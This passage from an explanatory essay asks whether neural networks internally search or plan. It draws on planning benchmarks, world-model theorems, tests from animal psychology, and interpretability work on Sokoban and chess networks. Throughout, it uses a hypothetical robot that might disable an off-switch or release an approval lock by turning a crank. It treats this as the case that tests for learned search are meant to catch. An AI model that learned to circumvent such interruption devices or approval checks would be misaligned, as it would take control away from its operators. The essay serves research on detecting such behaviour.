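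A search that fits within a network may still be hard to learn. NicholasKees and janus (2022), in *Searching for Search*, point out that a transformer, the architecture behind most language models, can't pass information from a layer back to itself within a forward pass, and that its layers usually don't share weights. To use a search step five times, the network therefore has to learn it five times, in different places. This makes search less compact than it appears, and favors methods with a few broad rounds over those with many narrow ones.

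### Tasks that rules can solve and tasks that need choices

Whether search is worth using also depends on the task. In *Learning How to Search for Plans with Exponentially Less Space*, Drexler, Fritzsche and colleagues (2026) measured this for 43 planning problems from two benchmark suites. For each problem, a language model wrote a policy as a set of rules. An ordinary rule has to be safe whatever it leads to, so the program following it never has to go back. The language model could also write a "choose" rule, which has the program try one option and return to try another if the first fails.

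Of the 43 policies, 32 contained no choice points. They covered tasks such as stacking blocks, delivering parcels and loading a ferry. Almost all of the training tasks were small, with at most 65 objects, while some test tasks had thousands. The rules still worked better than a general search in these domains, solving 1,486 of 1,500 test tasks, compared with 1,117 for the best conventional planner tested.

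The other 11 policies, including those for Sokoban, peg solitaire and the card game Freecell, needed choice points. In Sokoban, where a player pushes boxes around a warehouse, a legal push can leave a box stuck for good, and no simple rule identifies all such pushes in advance. The 11 policies solved 223 of 390 test tasks, while the same conventional planner solved 281.

The division has a mathematical reason. A policy of this type without choice points can determine in polynomial time whether a task has a solution, meaning that the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of objects. It therefore can't cover every task in a domain where that question is NP-hard, unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. Policies with choice points can handle problems in NP, whose solutions are quick to check but may be slow to find. However, their running time can grow exponentially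 with the number of real choices.

The need for search also depended on the available concepts. When Drexler and colleagues removed features that relate several objects at once, choice points appeared in four domains that had not needed any. Similarly, a network that represents a task poorly may have to search where a network with a better representation could act directly.

These policies are symbolic programs that a language model wrote and other software checked, so they show what the tasks require, not what gradient descent finds. The off-switch grid belongs with the easy tasks, since one rule about pressing a reachable button is enough. A circumvention that requires many steps, some of them irreversible, is more like Sokoban, and a policy without search would be less likely to manage it reliably. But the mathematical limit applies to solving every task in a domain, so it does not rule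 out a policy without search that defeats a safeguard once, which is enough to concern anyone relying on that safeguard.

### What a general agent must know about its environment

A system can search for plans only if it can predict the effects of actions. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that any agent able to pursue a wide enough range of goals has learned to make such predictions, at least implicitly.

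Their agent takes in the history so far and a goal, and outputs an action. A goal can be a sequence of subgoals, such as reaching one cell and then another, or a choice between sequences. The number of subgoals in the longest sequence is the goal's depth. The theorem assumes that the environment has finitely many states and at least two actions, that its rules don't change, that every state is reachable from every other, and that the agent observes everything and acts deterministically. It also assumes competence. For every goal of depth up to $n$, where $n$ is more than 1, the agent's chance of success is at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible. Let $P$ be the true probability that an action in some state leads to a particular next state. The agent's policy then determines an estimate $\hat P$ with

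$$\left|\hat P - P\right| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

The proof uses the agent's choices between goals to recover probabilities. To find out how often the tile halts a robot, one could let the robot choose between two goals: that the tile halts it at most $r$ times in $n$ attempts, or that the tile halts it more than $r$ times. A competent robot picks the more likely one, so the value of $r$ at which its choice changes reveals the probability.

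For the interruption tile with $P$ = 0.5 and a robot with $\delta$ = 0.1, the error is at most 0.075 if the robot can handle goals of depth 101. At depth 11, the bound is 0.24, which is too loose to be much use. The theorem is also weak for rare events. If an interruption happens only 1% of the time, the bound at depth 101 is about 1.5 percentage points, which is larger than the probability itself, so the robot could be competent in this sense without having learned that interruptions happen.

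Richens and colleagues also showed that the result fails for agents optimized only for the immediate outcome of each action. Such an agent's policy can be optimal and contain no information about the transition probabilities. The policy of a robot trained for one goal also contains little information about them. If the robot chooses one of 4 moves in each of 200 states, its policy can be recorded in at most 400 bits, which is too few to specify every transition probability precisely.

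In *World Models in Pieces*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) criticize the demanding assumption that an agent is competent on every goal. They prove that if an agent is less than optimal and chooses actions from the current state and goal alone, no failure rate below 1 holds for goals of every depth, because there is always some goal deep enough that the agent fails. This is consistent with the theorem, which fixes a maximum depth and whose proof needs only a small set of goals. In experiments with 20 states and 5 actions, Richens and colleagues recovered fairly accurate models even from agents that failed completely on some goals. But the criticism counts against reading the theorem as showing that capable agents model everything well.

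Lu and colleagues replace the general guarantee with separate ones for individual transitions, using goals whose best chance of success depends on only one probability. For a transition that passes their test,

$$\left|\hat P - P\right| \le \frac{1}{2(n+1)(1-2\delta)} + \frac{\delta}{1-2\delta}\,P(1-P),$$

with $\delta$ below one half. For the interruption tile, with the same numbers as before, this gives 0.037, half of the earlier bound. The test needs the true probability as an input, so it checks what an agent knows about a transition that people already understand. This is a better fit for safeguards. A robot may have a poor model of most of a warehouse and an excellent one of the off-switch, and the second is enough to get round it.

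The assumption that the agent fully observes its environment is also restrictive. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) relaxes it, along with the requirement that the agent act deterministically.

### Why a world model is not a search

If someone can recover a model of the environment from an agent's choices, the agent must contain that information, but it need not use the information to compare plans. Richens and colleagues state this limit of their theorem explicitly. A huge table listing the right action for every history and goal would satisfy their assumptions, and one could extract a world model from it, even though the table never predicts anything.

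*Inverting the Bellman Equation* (2026) gives a less artificial example, in which an agent was trained to move the tip of a simulated two-jointed arm to four target positions. The agent learned by Q-learning, with no model or planner. The experimenters nevertheless extracted an accurate model of the arm from the agent's learned values and used that model to train nearly optimal policies for three tasks. Agents that performed better also contained more accurate models, with a rank correlation of −0.98 between an agent's return and its model's error.

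On similar grounds, *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) objects to including a world model in the definition of reasoning, because doing so "conflates the information a system has with the computation it performs". The same distinction applies to planning, since a street map contains every route through a city, but using it still requires finding one.

A learned model of the environment does make search more dangerous, though. A policy that represents what the button does, but has never used that information to compare routes, could start doing so if further training or written reasoning supplied the missing computation. A policy without that information would first have to learn what the button does. Developers could also improve safety by extracting the learned model and using it to check an agent's plans.

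### The trouble with looking for "search"

If a world model isn't enough to show that a network searches, researchers would have to find the search itself, and it isn't clear what they should look for. NicholasKees and janus began with the broad idea that search reduces a large space of possibilities to one answer. An image classifier also does this, discarding irrelevant detail layer by layer until it reaches a single label, yet hardly anyone worries that it is searching for plans.

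A narrow definition has the opposite problem, because it can miss searches that take an unexpected form. An experimenter might look for candidate moves inside a chess network and find none because the network searches over threats instead. When there is a serious threat, every good plan has to deal with it, so a search over threats can rule out most moves without representing any of them individually. Chess masters see familiar groups of pieces as single units, and a network may similarly have compressed its options into units that nobody would recognize. A negative result therefore shows only that the network doesn't search in a form the experiment could detect.

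In one reply to their essay, the author tried to define search so that it covered random generation with pruning, gradient descent and binary search, which halves the set of options at every step. The resulting definition was so broad that the author called it useless for finding search in a network. Since a forward pass has a limited number of steps, a network might only approximate search with a series of heuristics, and there would then be no line between the two. The author suggested looking instead for components of search, such as generating, evaluating or eliminating options. These are easier to define, though finding one would not show that the network has a consistent goal.

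Whether a system can assemble a circumvention that training never rewarded is a narrower criterion than a general definition of search, and a more useful one for safeguards. Suppose a robot has learned separately what levers do and how to cross a corridor. In a new warehouse, a lever happens to switch off the device that interrupts the robot. The robot meets the criterion if it pulls the lever because doing so leads to an uninterrupted route, whether it compared whole routes, worked backward from the obstacle or approximated either method with heuristics. A robot that pulls every lever it passes also disables the device but doesn't meet the criterion.

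This ability comes in degrees. A robot that can combine two unfamiliar steps but not six would defeat a lever in plain view and probably fail to defeat one behind a locked door.

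## Tests that tell a stored response from a search

A robot that pulls a lever to clear its path can look exactly like one that pulls every lever it passes, as long as both stay in the same warehouse. Psychologists have a similar problem with rats that press levers for food, and they solve it by changing the situation so that habit and planning lead to different choices. Researchers can do the same with a neural network, and can also read and alter its activations.

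### Outcome devaluation

Investigators began using outcome devaluation as a test of habit in the 1980s, according to *Place vs. Response Learning*. A rat learns to press a lever for food, and the experimenters then make it dislike the food, usually by pairing the food with an injection of lithium chloride, which causes illness. If the rat keeps pressing the lever, the pressing is a habit, but if it stops, it was pressing to get the food.

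Akam, Costa and Dayan (2015), in *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?*, describe a version of the devaluation test with two levers that deliver pellets of different flavors. Only one flavor then becomes associated with illness. A rat that felt less motivated would press both levers less, so a drop on only one lever shows that the rat connects that lever with its pellet. The levers deliver no food during the test, so the rat can't learn from new experience which one to avoid. Animals are usually sensitive to devaluation at first but can lose this sensitivity with extensive training.

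To run this test on a network with fixed weights, developers have to include the change in the network's input, for example by setting the listed value of a delivery to zero.

However, an agent can pass this test without planning. Russek, Momennejad and colleagues (2017), in *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms*, studied agents that store a map of where their usual behavior leads, separately from the rewards. Such an agent calculates the value of a situation $s$ as

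$$V(s) = \sum_{s'} M(s,s')\,R(s'),$$

where $M(s,s')$ is the number of future visits to $s'$ that it expects, with later visits counting for less, and $R(s')$ is the reward there. Suppose that each step of delay reduces the weight of a visit by 10% and that the robot's usual route takes 8 steps. The entry in $M$ that links the start to the goal is then 0.9⁸, or about 0.43, so a goal worth 50 points gives the start a value of about 21.5. If the delivery becomes worthless, this value drops to zero immediately. The robot loses interest in the goal just as a planner would, although it has not worked through the route step by step.

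### The two-step task

In *Model-based influences on humans’ choices and striatal prediction errors*, Daw, Gershman and colleagues (2011) designed a task that separates stored values from planning while people keep learning. On each trial, a person chooses between two symbols, A and B. Choosing A leads to state *a* 70% of the time and to state *b* 30% of the time, while B does the reverse. In each state the person makes another choice, which may pay money, and the chances of payment change slowly.

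Trials with a rare transition are the informative ones. Suppose A unexpectedly leads to *b*, where the person wins money. A learner that reinforces whatever came before a reward will tend to choose A again, whereas a planner will tend to switch to B, because *b* now looks more valuable and B is more likely to lead there.

The table below shows this for a person who has just chosen A. Each state has a single value, and every value starts at 0.5. A reward moves the relevant value halfway to 1, and no reward moves it halfway to 0. After a rewarded rare transition, the planner values A at 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.75 = 0.575 and B at 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.75 = 0.675.

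| What happened after A | Stored values of A and B | Likely next choice | Planner's values of A and B | Likely next choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common transition, reward | 0.75 and 0.50 | A | 0.675 and 0.575 | A |
| Common transition, no reward | 0.25 and 0.50 | B | 0.325 and 0.425 | B |
| Rare transition, reward | 0.75 and 0.50 | A | 0.575 and 0.675 | B |
| Rare transition, no reward | 0.25 and 0.50 | B | 0.425 and 0.325 | A |

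The 17 people in the experiment showed signs of both strategies. When Daw and colleagues fitted a model that mixed the two, the median weight was 61% on stored values and 39% on planning. But some of the apparent reliance on stored values may have come from confusion about the task. Hare and Feher da Silva (2020), in *Humans primarily use model-based inference in the two-stage task*, found that people who received more detailed instructions relied mainly on planning, and showed that a pure planner with a wrong model of the task can appear to rely partly on stored values.

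### Habits that look like plans

The opposite mistake matters more for safeguards, because developers would think that a network can work out new plans when it has only learned a clever rule. Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2018), in *Prefrontal cortex as a meta-reinforcement learning system*, trained a recurrent network, which carries information from one step to the next in its activations. Its input included its last action and the resulting reward. The training algorithm was model-free, meaning that it reinforced successful actions without a model of the environment. With its weights frozen after training, the network could still adapt to new problems because its activations kept track of recent results.

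On a version of the two-step task with 80% common transitions, its choices followed the planner's pattern. The errors in its reward predictions closely matched those of a planning algorithm ($r^2$ = 0.89) and were unrelated to those of a model-free algorithm.

Akam and colleagues had already shown that much simpler strategies can produce such choices. They simulated an agent that uses the location of the last reward as a cue. It learns to choose A after a reward in *a* or no reward in *b*, and B after a reward in *b* or no reward in *a*. These rules reproduce all four of the planner's choices in the table, but the agent never predicts where A or B will lead. It can learn the rules by ordinary reinforcement, since the place where it last found a reward indicates which choice is likely to be rewarded next.

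Another of their agents keeps a running estimate of which state is more likely to give a reward and has a fixed response to each estimate. On a simplified version of the task, it did about as well as the planner, which won a reward on 64.9% of trials. An agent with ordinary stored values won a reward on 59.4%.

Testing whether rewards from earlier trials affect choices identifies the agent that uses only the last reward. A planner's choices also reflect rewards from several trials back, though the influence of older rewards gradually declines. Wang and colleagues found this decline in their network, but the agent with a running estimate shows it too. *Learning to reinforcement learn* (2016), an earlier paper on the same approach, reported a similar result on the two-step task and suggested that the network probably did not plan.

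More recent evidence supports that suspicion. Li, Benna and Mattar (2025), in *Discovering cognitive strategies with tiny recurrent neural networks*, trained a new network of this kind and examined how each trial shifted its preference between the two actions. Apart from small deviations, the shifts resembled those of an agent that estimates which state currently gives rewards, rather than those of a planner.

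Occasionally reversing the transitions, so that A starts leading mostly to *b*, improves the test. Fixed rules that link a reward's location to the next choice then stop working, but a planner that updates its model can still do well. *The Anterior Cingulate Cortex Predicts Future States to Mediate Model-Based Action Selection* describes a task of this type for mice.

### Detours and extra computation

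A detour test changes the route instead of the reward. Russek and colleagues simulated an agent that learns the shortest path to a reward in a maze, then blocked that path with a barrier. They let the agent encounter the barrier only from the neighboring cell, then returned it to the start. A planner takes the new shortest path on its first attempt, while an agent with stored values heads for the barrier because its values near the start have not changed.

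The agent with a stored map of visits also fails, although it passes devaluation. Its experience at the barrier updates the map for the neighboring cell, but the entry linking the start to the goal stays at 0.43. According to Russek and colleagues, no choice of settings fixes this. An agent can pass if it updates its stored values by replaying remembered experience before it returns to the start. A network with frozen weights can't update them this way, though it may have learned a general rule for getting around barriers.

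Another test relies on the time planning takes. Russek and colleagues note that an agent with stored values can choose in one step by looking up the answer, whereas standard planning requires several rounds of calculation. Developers can therefore let a recurrent network run for extra rounds before its first move and see whether it does better.

An improvement alone is weak evidence of search, because the extra rounds of computation may only help the network recognize the current situation. A larger improvement on problems with longer solutions would be more convincing. No improvement is also ambiguous, since the network may have already finished its search or may never have learned to use additional rounds. Researchers have applied detour and extra-computation tests to networks that play games.

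### Linear probes

A linear probe is a simple formula that tries to read a property from a network's activations. If $h$ is the list of activations in one layer, the probe calculates

$$\hat y = w \cdot h + b,$$

and the experimenters choose $w$ and $b$ so that $\hat y$ matches the property on examples where they know the answer. For instance, they could record a robot's activations in 1,000 warehouses, half of them with a locked door, and fit a probe that indicates whether the door is locked. If the probe works in other warehouses, the activations contain this information.

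The network may not use the information a probe finds. Suppose that two activations are both 1 when the door is locked and 0 when it is open, but only the first affects the robot's next move. A probe can tell whether the door is locked equally well from either, but changing the second has no effect on the robot. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that such information can be left over from earlier processing.

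*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found this mismatch in image networks that count objects. In the final layer, a probe could read the count accurately from the parts of the network that represented the objects, but altering those parts did not change the answer. In the middle layers, altering the corresponding parts did change the answer, even though a probe could read the count from them only poorly.

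The choice of probe also matters. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) found that probes without a penalty on large weights could read a quantity along directions in the activations where interventions did not have the expected effect. *Probing Classifiers* (2021) discusses a further problem with more complex probes, which is that they may infer something the network doesn't use. For example, a probe powerful enough to solve a maze could compute the shortest route from the activations of a network that had represented only the walls.

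### Ablation and activation patching

Researchers have to change a network's activations to find out what it uses. In ablation, they disable a component and measure how the behavior changes. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) lists several ways to do this, including setting the component's activations to zero, to their average or to values from another input. If ablating a group of activations makes the robot ignore the off-switch button but still avoid crates and reach its goal, the detour to the button depends on that group. If the robot also starts bumping into crates, the ablation has only damaged its navigation. If nothing changes, another part of the network may be performing the same function.

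Lesions serve a similar purpose in animals. Russek and colleagues cite studies in which damage to one part of the striatum, a region deep in the brain, stopped rodents from adjusting to devaluation. Rodents with damage to a neighboring part could still adjust, even after enough training to normally make their behavior habitual.

Nikankin and colleagues used activation patching on arithmetic, replacing activations with values from another problem. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives advice on the method, and *PatchLens* (2026) gives a simple example. A language model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The experimenters run the Colosseum sentence again, but replace the activation at one layer and position with the one from the Eiffel Tower sentence. If the model now answers "Paris", that activation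 carries the information that distinguishes the two cases.

A successful activation patch shows that the activation influences the answer, but not how the network arrived at it. Patching can change a network's answer about where the Eiffel Tower is, which is presumably a stored fact, so a successful patch is not by itself evidence of search.

### A new kind of lock on the grid

Suppose a robot has learned to press the off-switch button on the original grid and has used cranks that raise and lower shutters. A visible cable always connects a crank to what it moves. The developers then put the robot in a warehouse where a bolt locks the corridor until an operator approves the delivery. The bolt's cable runs to one of two cranks, and turning that crank releases the bolt without approval. Training never included a crank connected to a lock.

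Only the robot's first attempt in each warehouse should count, because a network with memory, like Wang and colleagues', could try one crank and then the other. The developers should also vary which crank is connected. A robot that chose at random would pick the connected crank on ten first attempts in a row only about one time in a thousand.

The two-step version is an exception because it needs repeated attempts. It has two corridors, each with a bolt, and only one corridor leads to the goal at any given time. Each crank usually releases one bolt but sometimes releases the other.

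| Test | Suggests a stored response | Suggests a newly worked-out plan | Why it may be ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Devaluation: the delivery becomes worthless | Robot still turns the crank | Robot leaves the crank alone | A stored map also adjusts to new rewards |
| Two-step version | Repeats whichever crank preceded success | Picks the crank that usually releases the useful bolt | A learned rule can imitate planning unless the connections change |
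| Detour: crates block the usual way to the crank | Walks up to the crates | Takes a new route at once | It may have a general rule for avoiding crates |
| Extra computation before the first move | No improvement | More improvement when the solution is longer | Search may already be complete |
| Probe for which crank releases the bolt | Cannot read it | Can read it before the robot moves | The network may not use it, or may store it in a form the probe misses |
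| Ablation of activations that track the cable | Robot still turns the same crank | Robot picks the wrong crank but walks normally | A rule to follow cables needs the same activations |
| Patching from a warehouse with the other crank connected | Robot keeps to its original crank | Robot goes to the other crank | A rule to follow cables gives the same result |

The robot could pass several of these tests by following a rule such as "follow the cable from whatever blocks the way, and turn the crank." It could have learned this rule from shutters, in which case it would be defeating the new lock with a stored response. To check for this, the developers could connect the crank to a shutter as well, so that turning it releases the bolt but also closes the corridor. A robot that follows the rule would still turn the crank, while one that predicts the result would leave it alone and wait for approval.

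Patching could then test whether the prediction influences the decision. Suppose the developers find activations that represent the corridor's state after the crank turns, separately from its current state. They could change the predicted state from "open" to "blocked" in a warehouse where the crank would work. If the robot then no longer heads for the crank on its first move, its choice depends on the prediction. That would be strong evidence that it worked out the circumvention itself, but not that it compared several plans.

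Failure on the new lock would not show that the robot lacks internal search, because it may search well but have a poor model of what this crank does. Success is evidence of search only if the developers know that training contained nothing similar. They can check this for a robot trained on a few thousand grids, but rarely for a language model.

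## Planning found inside networks that play games

Researchers have applied many of these tests to networks that play Sokoban and chess. Both games have exact rules, and many positions have one best line of play, so researchers know which future moves to look for inside a network. The networks described here choose their moves without an external search program.

### A Sokoban network that plays better after a wait

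In Sokoban, the player must push every box onto a target and can't pull boxes back. In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) trained a recurrent network to play on small boards with four boxes. Each of the network's three layers stores a grid of activations that lines up with the squares of the board. The network runs all three layers three times before every move and keeps its activations for the next move. It learned from reward alone, with no model of the game and no search to imitate.

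Guez and colleagues tested the network's behavior without looking inside it. They checked whether it could handle new situations, learn from limited data and make use of extra time, as they expected a planner to do. After a billion training steps, it solved 99% of levels it had never seen, compared with 84% for an agent designed to simulate moves ahead. On levels with seven boxes, its performance dropped by only 3.5%.

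When they made the network wait for up to ten steps before its first move, it solved about 5% more levels of medium difficulty. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, trained a new network of the same design and measured a 4.7% gain in its solve rate from six extra steps. The gain was larger on levels with longer solutions, as one would expect if the network used the time to work further ahead. On the levels that it solved only with extra time, the network without that time pushed the first box onto a target about four steps too early. However, the gain did not depend on how many positions the standard search algorithm A* had to examine, so the network probably doesn't run anything similar to A*.

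The network also gains extra time by sometimes walking in a circle without touching a box, although every step reduces its reward. Most of these circles begin within the first five steps of a level, before the network has made any irreversible push. When Taufeeque and colleagues forced the network to wait for six steps at the start, about 75% of the early circles disappeared. They also trained versions that were penalized less for standing still than for moving, and these replaced many of the circling steps with standing still.

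Nobody designed this behavior. By contrast, Salla and Stepputtis (2026), in *Learning When to Think*, designed a policy to choose how long to compute. The policy used an average of 3.3 of its eight available rounds, but on two of twelve tasks it did worse than a policy that always used one round, so extra computation doesn't necessarily mean planning.

A network with memory can pace, taking a harmless action and continuing to compute during the next forward pass. This weakens the argument that the fixed length of a forward pass limits internal search. On a warehouse floor, pacing might look like hesitation.

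### Plans that researchers can read and rewrite

Taufeeque and colleagues distinguished a plan, which is a sequence of future actions, from a search, which requires comparing several full or partial plans. A network can have a plan without searching, for example if it stores one route for each kind of level.

Linear probes trained on the network's activations predicted, for each square, the direction in which the network would later push a box from it. They correctly predicted over 90% of box moves 50 steps in advance. While the network waited or walked in circles, the plan decoded from its activations became longer and matched its later moves more closely. The plans were worse at the start of a circle than at comparable moments, and they then improved about 60% faster per step.

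Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied another network of this type and tested whether it followed the plans that probes could read. They built levels with a short route and a long one, and edited the activations so that the network would represent the long route as its plan. If $g_q$ is the list of activations for square $q$ and $w_k$ is the direction that a probe associates with plan $k$ (such as "push left from here"), the edit is

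$$g_q' = g_q + w_k.$$

They also added a vector meaning "never" to squares on the short route. The table shows how often the network then solved the level by the long route, and how often it did so after edits of similar size from untrained probes.

| Edited layer | Player takes the long route | With untrained probe | Box takes the long route | With untrained probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
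| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

These levels were simple and handmade. On difficult standard levels, Taufeeque and colleagues used a more precise edit and changed a box's direction as intended in 49.3% of attempts. Many failures were edits that would have pushed a box somewhere it would get stuck. The success rate rose to 82.5% when they counted an attempt as successful if the box could be sent in any new direction without getting stuck. Edits to the player's own planned movements succeeded in only 20.7% of attempts on the same measure.

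When the researchers stopped editing, the network usually formed a better plan and followed that instead. Similarly, if developers removed a circumvention from a robot's plan without changing whatever had produced it, the robot might construct the same plan again a few steps later.

Bush and colleagues also watched plans form, with several routes growing at a time, forward from boxes and backward from targets. They described this as resembling a parallel search from both ends. In some examples, the network began with an obvious route that turned out to be blocked, then replaced it with a longer one. In others, it changed which box it would push to which target. The network also passed a form of the detour test, adapting its plans when walls appeared or disappeared in the middle of a level, which had never happened in training.

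### How the network builds a route

Probes can show that a plan changes, but not which parts of the network change it. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, traced much of this process to individual weights. Each of the network's three layers has 32 channels, or grids of activations. The researchers found that 59 of these 96 channels, which they call path channels, mark future movements directly. For example, high values along a row in one path channel mean the network will push a box right along that row.

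To check that the network relies on the path channels, the researchers erased the information these channels carried over from earlier steps, while still letting them respond to the current board. This lowered the solve rate by 57.6%, while doing the same to the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5%. The comparison is slightly unfair because there are more path channels, but erasing this information from 37 randomly chosen path channels still lowered the solve rate by 41.3%.

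Routes develop through small sets of weights called kernels, which the network applies in the same way at every square. Leaving out turns, a simplified version of the process is

$$x_d(q) \leftarrow f\Big(x_d(q) + \alpha\, x_d(q-d) + \beta\, x_d(q+d) + u_d(q) - \gamma \sum_{d' \neq d} x_{d'}(q)\Big),$$

where $x_d(q)$ is how strongly the network marks square $q$ for a push in direction $d$, and $q-d$ and $q+d$ are the squares just behind and just ahead. The function $f$ keeps the values within a fixed range.

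The input $u_d(q)$ is positive beside boxes and targets, which starts a short path segment at each. The $\alpha$ term then extends segments forward from the boxes, and the $\beta$ term extends them backward from the targets. Other kernels allow turns but have smaller weights, so paths tend to continue straight until something stops them.

Obstacles make $u_d(q)$ negative. Suppose a path runs three squares to the right and then hits a wall. The negative value at the wall spreads back along the path through the same backward term that extends routes from targets. It cancels the last few squares, and a route that branches off earlier can grow in their place. Taufeeque and colleagues describe this as a form of backtracking.

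The last term makes different directions on the same square inhibit each other. For example, if each round doubled the difference between two directions while their sum stayed at 1, strengths of 0.52 and 0.48 would become 0.82 and 0.18 after four rounds, so a tiny initial advantage would settle the choice. In a level with two equally good routes, the network marked both at first, and then one suppressed the other. When the researchers removed the weights through which the two directions compete, both routes stayed active.

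This competition affects only the short-term channels, which represent moves in the near future. Separate long-term channels represent later moves, so two boxes can cross the same square in different directions at different times. The second box's long-term channel is active well before the first box moves, and its short-term channel takes over once the first box has moved.

The researchers also used their understanding of the mechanism to improve it. In the 2024 study, a version of the network adapted to larger boards could follow zigzag corridors on boards up to 15 × 15, but failed on bigger ones no matter how much time it had to compute. In the 2025 study, multiplying the extension kernels by 1.4 made longer paths stable, and the network solved a 40 × 40 level. The researchers found the same kinds of kernels, and the competition between directions, in four other networks they trained from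 different random starting points.

Editing path channels directly also gave better control than editing along the directions found by probes. Direct edits produced the intended kind of change in movement in 86.3% of cases for boxes and 53.2% for the player, compared with 82.5% and 20.7% for probe-based edits. The probes had also picked up channels that correlated with the plan but didn't control it.

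### How much of this is search

| Part of a search | Evidence in the Sokoban network |
|---|---|
| Predicting what an action does | Kernels encode how a push in each direction moves a box |
| Generating alternatives | The network can mark two routes for the same box at once |
| Eliminating alternatives | Negative values spread back from obstacles |
| Choosing between alternatives | The stronger direction on a square suppresses the others |
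| Scoring whole plans | No separate score for each plan found |

The last row is the main reason for doubt. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues looked for a representation of each plan's value but didn't find one. They concluded, with low confidence, that the network doesn't compare several complete plans and pick the highest-valued one. The 2025 analysis found competing routes, but the network compares them at individual squares, using path strength as a rough local score.

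Path strength also differs from the reward the network trained on. Each step reduces the reward by 0.1 points, so a longer route yields less, but path strength doesn't reflect a route's length. The network still tends to take the shorter route because its two ends meet sooner. If each round added one square at each end, a route of 12 squares would be complete after 6 rounds and one of 16 squares after 8, so the shorter route would start suppressing the longer one before the longer one connected. The researchers used this insight to make the network choose the longer of two routes.

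*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* presents the network as a mesa-optimizer, Hubinger and colleagues' term for a trained network that is itself an optimizer. That classification depends on whether path strength counts as an explicitly represented objective. For safeguards, the classification matters less than the network's ability to assemble a route it has never taken, abandon that route when an obstacle blocks it and find another, all without scoring whole plans.

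It doesn't follow that this network could plan to disable an off-switch. Walls in Sokoban don't normally open, so training did little to teach the network that one action can remove an obstacle to another. The robot on the off-switch grid would need to represent this. But Guez and colleagues also trained the same kind of network on Boxworld, a game where an agent has to unlock boxes in the right order and can lose its chance of winning by opening the wrong one. The network learned to do this almost perfectly. The later studies analyzed networks that play Sokoban, so they don't show whether the Boxworld network plans in the same way.

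AI agents have since recovered some of these findings from a trained Sokoban network. In *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, Du and Chung (2026) gave a team of agents the network and asked whether it forms plans, without providing the answers or internet access. On average, the agents recovered 75.8% of 11 findings from the work of Bush and colleagues. They were better at finding representations of future moves than at using them to change the network's behavior, and they did not discover that it plans from both ends. This gives the original results some support, but the work is not fully independent, because Chung is an author of both papers and the earlier one may have been in the training data of the agents' underlying models.

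### Look-ahead in a chess network

*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studies the neural network of the chess engine Leela without its tree search. The network has 15 layers and picks a move in one forward pass. It keeps separate activations for each of the 64 squares, so researchers can examine what information it stores in the activations for a particular square.

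In one of Jenner and colleagues' puzzles, White sacrifices a knight on g6, a black pawn captures it, and White's rook delivers checkmate on h4. The researchers count each side's moves separately, so the rook move is the third. If the network looks ahead, information about h4 should influence its decision to play the knight to g6. They collected about 22,500 puzzles that the network solved but a weaker version did not, and found three kinds of evidence of looking ahead.

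The first evidence came from activation patching. The researchers made a small change to the board that altered the best move, then copied activations from the altered board into the original calculation, one square at a time. Patching the square where the third move would end had an unusually large effect. In layer 10, it lowered the log odds of the correct move (the logarithm of the ratio between its probability and that of all other moves combined) by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. The largest effect among the 61 squares with no special role in each puzzle averaged 0.55.

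They also found attention heads, the parts of the network that move information between squares, that link the squares of present and future moves. One head often passes information from the destination of the third move to the destination of the first. Blocking this single connection, out of about 1.5 million, lowered the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. A drop of 1.5 would reduce a probability of 50% to 18%. Other heads follow the way a particular piece moves, such as along rows and columns for a rook. When the researchers stopped these heads from carrying information about what the piece could do after the third move, the log odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of the puzzles they tested.

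A probe predicted the third move in the puzzles with 92% accuracy. The same kind of probe was only 15% accurate on a network with random weights, so the probe alone did not account for the higher accuracy.

The evidence of look-ahead is strong for some chess positions but not for chess in general. The puzzles were deliberately difficult, and in 83% of them the opponent's reply landed on the same square as the first move, usually because it captured a sacrificed piece. The effects were weaker in the other puzzles. In the interview *Erik Jenner on Learned Look-Ahead*, Jenner told Filan that some puzzles showed no effect at all. Jenner also didn't know whether the network works backward from an attractive checkmate or looks for good continuations from possible first moves.

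### Whether the chess network compares alternatives

Jenner and colleagues followed one line of play in each puzzle, so they did not test whether the network compares several. Cruz (2025) studied this question, and also examined later moves, in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*. Cruz detected information about a line as far as the seventh move, the player's own fourth, although a probe could identify that move with only low accuracy. In puzzles with an alternative line, disrupting the squares involved in one line often led the network to choose the other.

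A network that considers both lines would be expected to do this. But a network could also switch if separate heuristics produced the two moves and the experimenter disabled one heuristic. Jenner described to Filan an informal test that bears more directly on evaluation. In a few positions where two moves led to checkmate, the network's predicted chance of winning stayed high when one move was disrupted and dropped when both were. Jenner thought this suggested something like taking the maximum of the two lines, but the test covered only a few puzzles and the researchers never published it.

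Jenner and colleagues also had less control over the chess network than researchers have over the Sokoban one. Removing information about a future move made the network play worse, but Jenner told Filan they had no results showing that adding information made it choose a different planned move.

### Checkmates found and then discarded

A plan inside a network doesn't necessarily determine what the network does. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) studied the same chess network and found many puzzles in which its middle layers favored the right move but its final output did not. In some, the right move was an immediate checkmate.

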